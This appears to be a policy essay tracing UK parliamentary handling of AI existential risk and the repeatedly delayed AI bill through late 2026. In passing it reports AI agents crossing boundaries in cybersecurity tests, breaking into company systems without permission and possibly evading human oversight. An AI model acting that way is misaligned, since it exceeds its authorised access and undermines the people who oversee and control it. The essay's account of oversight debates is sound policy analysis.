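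Parliamentarians have discussed existential risk again since the inquiry, but nobody has shown that the inquiry prompted them. Lord Strasburger raised it in November 2024 in the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. He was criticising a different report, by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had put the likelihood of existential risk above zero but did not expect it to materialise within three years. Strasburger said this was little comfort to anyone hoping to live longer than that.

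In December 2025 Narayan acknowledged in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that models behaving in unintended ways could lead to a loss of control. The following month Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate on the risks of AI systems. He urged ministers to protect humanity from extinction by superintelligence and feared they might have only five years to do so. In its reply, recorded in the House of Lords' *AI Systems* (2026), the government said some experts believed AI could match the full range of human abilities by 2030. It also promoted AISI's alignment project, which was to distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable.

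These exchanges show that existential risk had become a respectable subject for a parliamentary question, but there is little sign that members drew on the inquiry when they raised it.

### Too little attention, or too much

Strasburger complained that the Lords committee had given existential risk seven of its report's 259 paragraphs. The Commons committee also gave it seven paragraphs in 2023, out of 124, and seven in 2024, out of 211. However, that was more than the final report gave to jobs (five) or liability (three).

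The more serious complaint is that the committee never examined Cohen's argument. It reported that people disagreed, then sided with the government's estimate. In its defence, the experts disagreed too, and eleven MPs were not going to settle the matter. In September 2023, for example, a witness told a Lords committee in published evidence that no universal form of intelligence could ever dominate. The MPs may also have needed cautious wording to reach agreement, since Metcalfe, who had dismissed Cohen's scenario in January, was one of the members who approved the interim report in July.

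Other critics thought extreme risks were getting too much attention. Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reports that in February 2024 the Lords committee told the government to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. Spending partly supports this complaint. Mian told the Commons committee that AISI had £100 million for that financial year and the next. This was ten times what ministers later offered regulators to prepare for AI.

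Clifford and Mian rejected the choice between present and future harms. Clifford counted bias as a safety risk, and said AISI had shown the summit a model that gave less ambitious advice when it had clues that the user was working class. Mian called the supposed split between campaigners against present harms and people worried about extinction "massively oversold". Both had an interest in defending the summit, but AISI's work did cover more than extinction. Some people who worry about extinction do separate the two kinds of harm sharply. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that problems such as bias were mundane by comparison.

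Clark was only partly reassured. He pointed out that American agencies were receiving detailed instructions about AI in policing, housing and immigration, while Britain's algorithmic transparency standard was still voluntary and had produced six records. Nearly all of the committee's specific recommendations concerned present harms, so if existential risk drew attention away from those harms, it did so in government rather than in this inquiry.

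### How these judgements look in late 2026

The committee's description of AI as a tool that makes no independent decisions is now the most outdated. AI agents carry out long tasks without a person choosing each step, and developers use them to help build the next generation of models. Osborne's puzzle about the paper and the plaster is no longer difficult for AI. Cohen advised preparing for powerful AI to arrive early because nobody knew when it would come, and his advice has held up much better.

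His regulatory proposal has become harder to carry out. In 2023 he could say that banning dangerous planning agents would leave an enormous range of valuable AI untouched. Companies have since made agents one of their main products, so such a ban would now cost them much more, and someone would have to decide which agents it covered.

Events have not refuted the committee's view that extinction is unlikely. No AI has done anything close to what Cohen described, though that is only weak evidence about more capable systems. The committee's suggestion that the risk "may not be an immediate concern" is harder to defend. Ministers are funding research into keeping AI under control, and AI agents have crossed boundaries during cybersecurity tests. There is a reasonable case that the risk has become more acute, which was the committee's condition for raising it at international meetings.

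The division between regulators and security services also looks less clear. A UK government paper on frontier AI argued that a model's risks depend on its abilities and how people use it, so it could be dangerous without matching humans at everything. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without permission, the company suffers an ordinary harm of the kind regulators handle. The incident is also evidence about whether people can control AI, a question the committee wanted to leave mainly to the security services.

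## The AI bill from Sunak to Burnham

AISI could not make a company submit a model for testing, and only Parliament could give it that power. From 2023 onwards, ministers of both main parties accepted that Britain would eventually need a law on AI. By early December 2026 they had not introduced one, and politicians had used the term "AI bill" for several quite different proposals.

| Date | Whose proposal | Who would have had new duties | Outcome |
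|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The Commons committee, taking up an idea from the white paper | Existing regulators | Sunak's government declined |
| 2024–25 | Labour | The few companies developing the most powerful models | Starmer's government published no bill |
| October 2026 | Burnham's government, as a clause in a cyber security bill | AI developers that supply essential services | Ministers tabled the clause |
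| November 2026 | A new Commons committee | Developers of frontier AI | The business secretary opposed a new AI law in December |

### The small bill that Sunak's government declined

The committee wanted a modest bill in 2023. In the AI white paper, ministers had said they expected to make regulators "have due regard" to its five principles, once there was parliamentary time. A regulator with this duty must properly consider the principles when making a decision, but may conclude that something else matters more. The committee thought the ministers' commitment alone justified "a tightly focused AI Bill", according to Computer Weekly.

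The committee argued mainly that, with an election expected in 2024, the session that opened in November 2023 was the last realistic chance to pass a law before late 2025. In a press release carried by Wired-Gov, it cited GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as an approach that had proved hard to depart from once established.

The King's Speech on 7 November did not mention an AI bill. Greg Clark called this disappointing in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), and warned that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international standard. The government formally replied nine days later. According to Wiggin, ministers did not want to rush to legislate.

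On 13 December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clark asked Michelle Donelan how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only made regulators consider the government's own principles. Donelan answered that regulators had to obey the law anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect of AI. Her main argument was that Parliament took about a year to pass a law, while the next models would arrive within six months and no country yet understood the risks. She said AISI could start testing models at once, while the EU's equivalent would not be fully working for two to three years.

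These were good reasons not to rely on a new law to deal with the next generation of models, but they did not justify refusing the duty on regulators, which placed no direct burden on developers and did not depend on knowing what frontier models could do. When Clark pointed out that the idea came from the white paper, Donelan replied that ministers had not promised to do it in that Parliament, or in isolation. She agreed that every country would have to legislate at some stage. Clark took her to mean that the government now had in mind a broader bill than the small one the committee wanted soon, but she gave no date for it.

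In February 2024 ministers set out the conditions on which they would introduce binding rules, which Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes. They would need to find that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and targeted measures were available that would reduce the risks;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively; and
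- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, called this "the policy version of Manyana". That is a little harsh, since the conditions were sensible, but they contained no thresholds or dates, and ministers would decide for themselves whether they had been met.

The committee's final report, three months later, addressed this weakness. It asked the next government to stand ready to legislate rather than introduce a bill immediately, to publish the conditions that would trigger legislation, and to report to Parliament every quarter. Publishing those conditions might have constrained ministers more than another demand for a bill. If the government had named a dangerous ability in 2024, it would have had to explain any failure to legislate once a model acquired it. No government is known to have published such conditions.

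### Labour's larger promise

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This would place duties on developers, whereas the bill the committee had wanted in 2023 would have placed them on regulators such as Ofcom. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these companies, but it did not include an AI bill in its list of planned bills.

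In January 2025, ministers replied to the committee's final report by restating their own policy and presenting it as agreement with the committee. The passage that Whittaker quotes from the reply repeats the King's Speech almost word for word. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises ministers as agreeing with the committee that AI legislation "is required", but the final report had asked the government only to be ready to legislate. In Wiggin's slightly different account, ministers welcomed the committee's findings on the need to legislate and would consult on "highly targeted" rules for frontier AI companies.

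The promised legal basis for AISI would have protected the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but would not necessarily have given it power over companies. Ministers said the purpose was to strengthen AISI's role in voluntary collaboration with developers.

Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025, but it did not open that spring. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration. In June it reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, which would take at least another year. Like Donelan, Kyle postponed a narrow bill in favour of a broader one. Copyright was also the subject on which developers and the creative industries were furthest from agreement.

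Researchers disagreed more about what should come first than about whether to regulate frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that ministers should first give existing regulators more money and publish a plan to close known gaps in the law. It said a bill on frontier AI would be justified only alongside these steps. The Commons committee's order of priorities in 2024 was similar.

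In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. They pointed out in July 2025 that Labour had promised to fill this gap a year earlier and had not done so. The regulator would apply broad principles that it could adapt as the technology changed. This partly answers Donelan's worry about writing a law too early, but it also leaves more to the regulator's judgement, and a company could reasonably complain that it did not know what the law required. They acknowledged that Britain lacks America's influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets.

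By January 2026, a year after the government had promised the legislation in writing, ministers would no longer say when a bill might appear. Asked about the timetable, Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", according to Parallel Parliament. After a new session began in 2026, a member of the House of Lords complained in a debate on 4 June that "wait and see" had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker was thinking of job applicants rejected by software they did not know about, a problem that a bill confined to frontier developers would have done little to address. Starmer left office without publishing either a frontier bill or a broader one.

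### A new government and a different vehicle

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by September 2026. That year the government abolished DSIT, the department the original committee was set up to examine. Much of DSIT's work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which was examined by a Commons committee of the same name. Narayan, now attending cabinet, worked from the Cabinet Office as well as the new department. The change made it harder to follow up on old recommendations. The ministers who had promised a bill in January 2025 had moved on, their department no longer existed, and none of the MPs who had questioned Donelan sat on the new committee.

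Meanwhile, pressure for a law was growing. AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and objected that large developers could pass liability to the businesses that used their systems. The committee wanted a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

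Narayan's own position was unclear. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chaired the new business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build one and copyright law prevented companies from training large models there.

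John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a claim for damages, which is different from a ban. In any case, most of the models people in Britain use are trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright is therefore a poor substitute for a safety law, even if it discourages some developers from training in Britain.

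On 12 October Narayan changed his emphasis. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created the first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. His point was that institutions matter as much as laws. But the comparison also supports the case for a law, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, while AISI still needed a company's permission to examine its models.

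The measures announced that day in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) did not include an AI bill. Ministers would instead consider adding protections to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and covered the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They wanted organisations to report serious AI incidents and near misses, and mentioned the danger of autonomous systems evading human oversight.

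A few days later they tabled a new clause. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would allow the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under these powers as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

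This gave ministers a quick route to legal powers. Oddly, though, the powers depended on who used a model, so they might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service relied on. Smith also objected that ministers had introduced such wide powers at the last stage for substantial amendments, with perhaps a single day for debate. The complaint is fair, particularly after ministers had spent three years justifying delay by saying they needed to get the law right.

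### A second Commons committee asks for a law

Byrne's committee worked much faster than Clark's. At its first hearing, on 13 October, it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of four leading developers. It agreed its first report four weeks later. The 2022 inquiry had taken ten months to reach that stage.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Some concerned what companies do before they release a model:

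- AISI had no legal right to examine a model, and nobody independent had to verify a company's claims about safety.
- No law controlled how companies trained, contained or used their most powerful models internally.
- Companies did not have to provide evidence of safety before release, or report serious incidents.
- The government could not order a company to stop.

The committee also wanted ministers to define which risks were acceptable, protect whistleblowers, and improve remedies for people harmed by AI. It was particularly concerned about irreversible releases, such as when a company lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It proposed targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

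This went far beyond the 2023 bill. Sunak's conditions for legislating, set out in February 2024, also now appear to have been largely met. The new committee had found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models, and had listed measures that might close the gaps. By tabling the cyber clause, ministers had implied that their existing powers were inadequate. Burnham's government had not adopted Sunak's conditions, but if it had, it would have struggled to justify waiting to legislate.

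On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must stay in control of AI. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He read from a letter in which AISI warned, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. He did not announce a bill, but offered the principles as the start of a conversation about global rules, which he would pursue when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

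### Whether a law would cost Britain access to frontier AI

Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a new law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He mainly feared that developers would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and officials feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

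Reynolds faced a real problem, because Britain has no general-purpose AI developer to rival the American ones and its cyber defences increasingly depend on foreign models. But his position was hard to reconcile with the clause his own government had tabled in October. The most likely explanation is that ministers wanted a power they could use selectively rather than a duty that applied to every release.

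The best numbers on the subject give Smith limited support. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no AI law during that time, so something else must explain its 7 per cent. Even if the EU's large and demanding AI Act caused the whole difference of four percentage points, companies still released 89 per cent of models in the EU without extra delay. However, the percentages count every release equally, and losing one model that finds security flaws could matter more than waiting for ten others. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so companies would give up less by leaving it out.

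The officials' fear about AISI is also an argument against relying on voluntary access. If a company would withdraw its cooperation because Parliament gave a regulator some power over it, the government already has to consider that company's wishes before deciding what to regulate. The new committee made roughly this objection. A law would not remove the government's dependence on such companies, however, because the only serious penalty available against an American company may be to exclude it from the British market, which Reynolds wanted to avoid.

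In 2023 the Commons committee feared that Britain would lose influence by legislating too late. The EU did legislate first. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and British companies that sell AI in the EU have to comply with it. But the Act has not become the default elsewhere in the way that GDPR did. Developers have released some models later in Europe than in America, which they would have had less reason to do if they had adopted the EU's rules everywhere. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. The committee had also expected American rules to spread, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the most important of them, Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

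Clark was therefore right that the committee's timetable was the last chance for an early law. He was probably wrong about who would benefit from the delay, since no international standard had been settled by late 2026.

### How much of this the committee can claim

The committee did get ministers to commit themselves publicly. When Clark questioned her, Donelan had to explain why the government had not acted on its own white paper, and she conceded that legislation would come. The final report then obliged Labour to put its promise of binding rules in a formal reply to Parliament, which critics could quote when the bill failed to appear.

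The contents of the later proposals suggest that they had other sources. Labour published its manifesto sixteen days after the final report, which left very little time for the report to produce a new policy on regulating developers, and the committee had not recommended that policy. The October clause followed a series of cyber attacks. Burnham attributed his four principles to AISI, other leaders and conversations with AI companies. He did not name a select committee, even though Byrne had just told him that the principles echoed a report published twelve days earlier. It is hard to credit that report with the principles, and the case for crediting an inquiry that ended in May 2024 is much weaker.

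Clark's committee may have had some influence on Byrne's. Both committees were troubled that AISI could examine models only when companies allowed it, and Clark's had reported the problem in 2024. But Byrne's committee held its own hearings, and its summary cited recent incidents without mentioning the earlier inquiry. Both Labour's plan and the clause as Smith described it omitted the duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles, the one measure that Clark's committee had specifically wanted in its bill.
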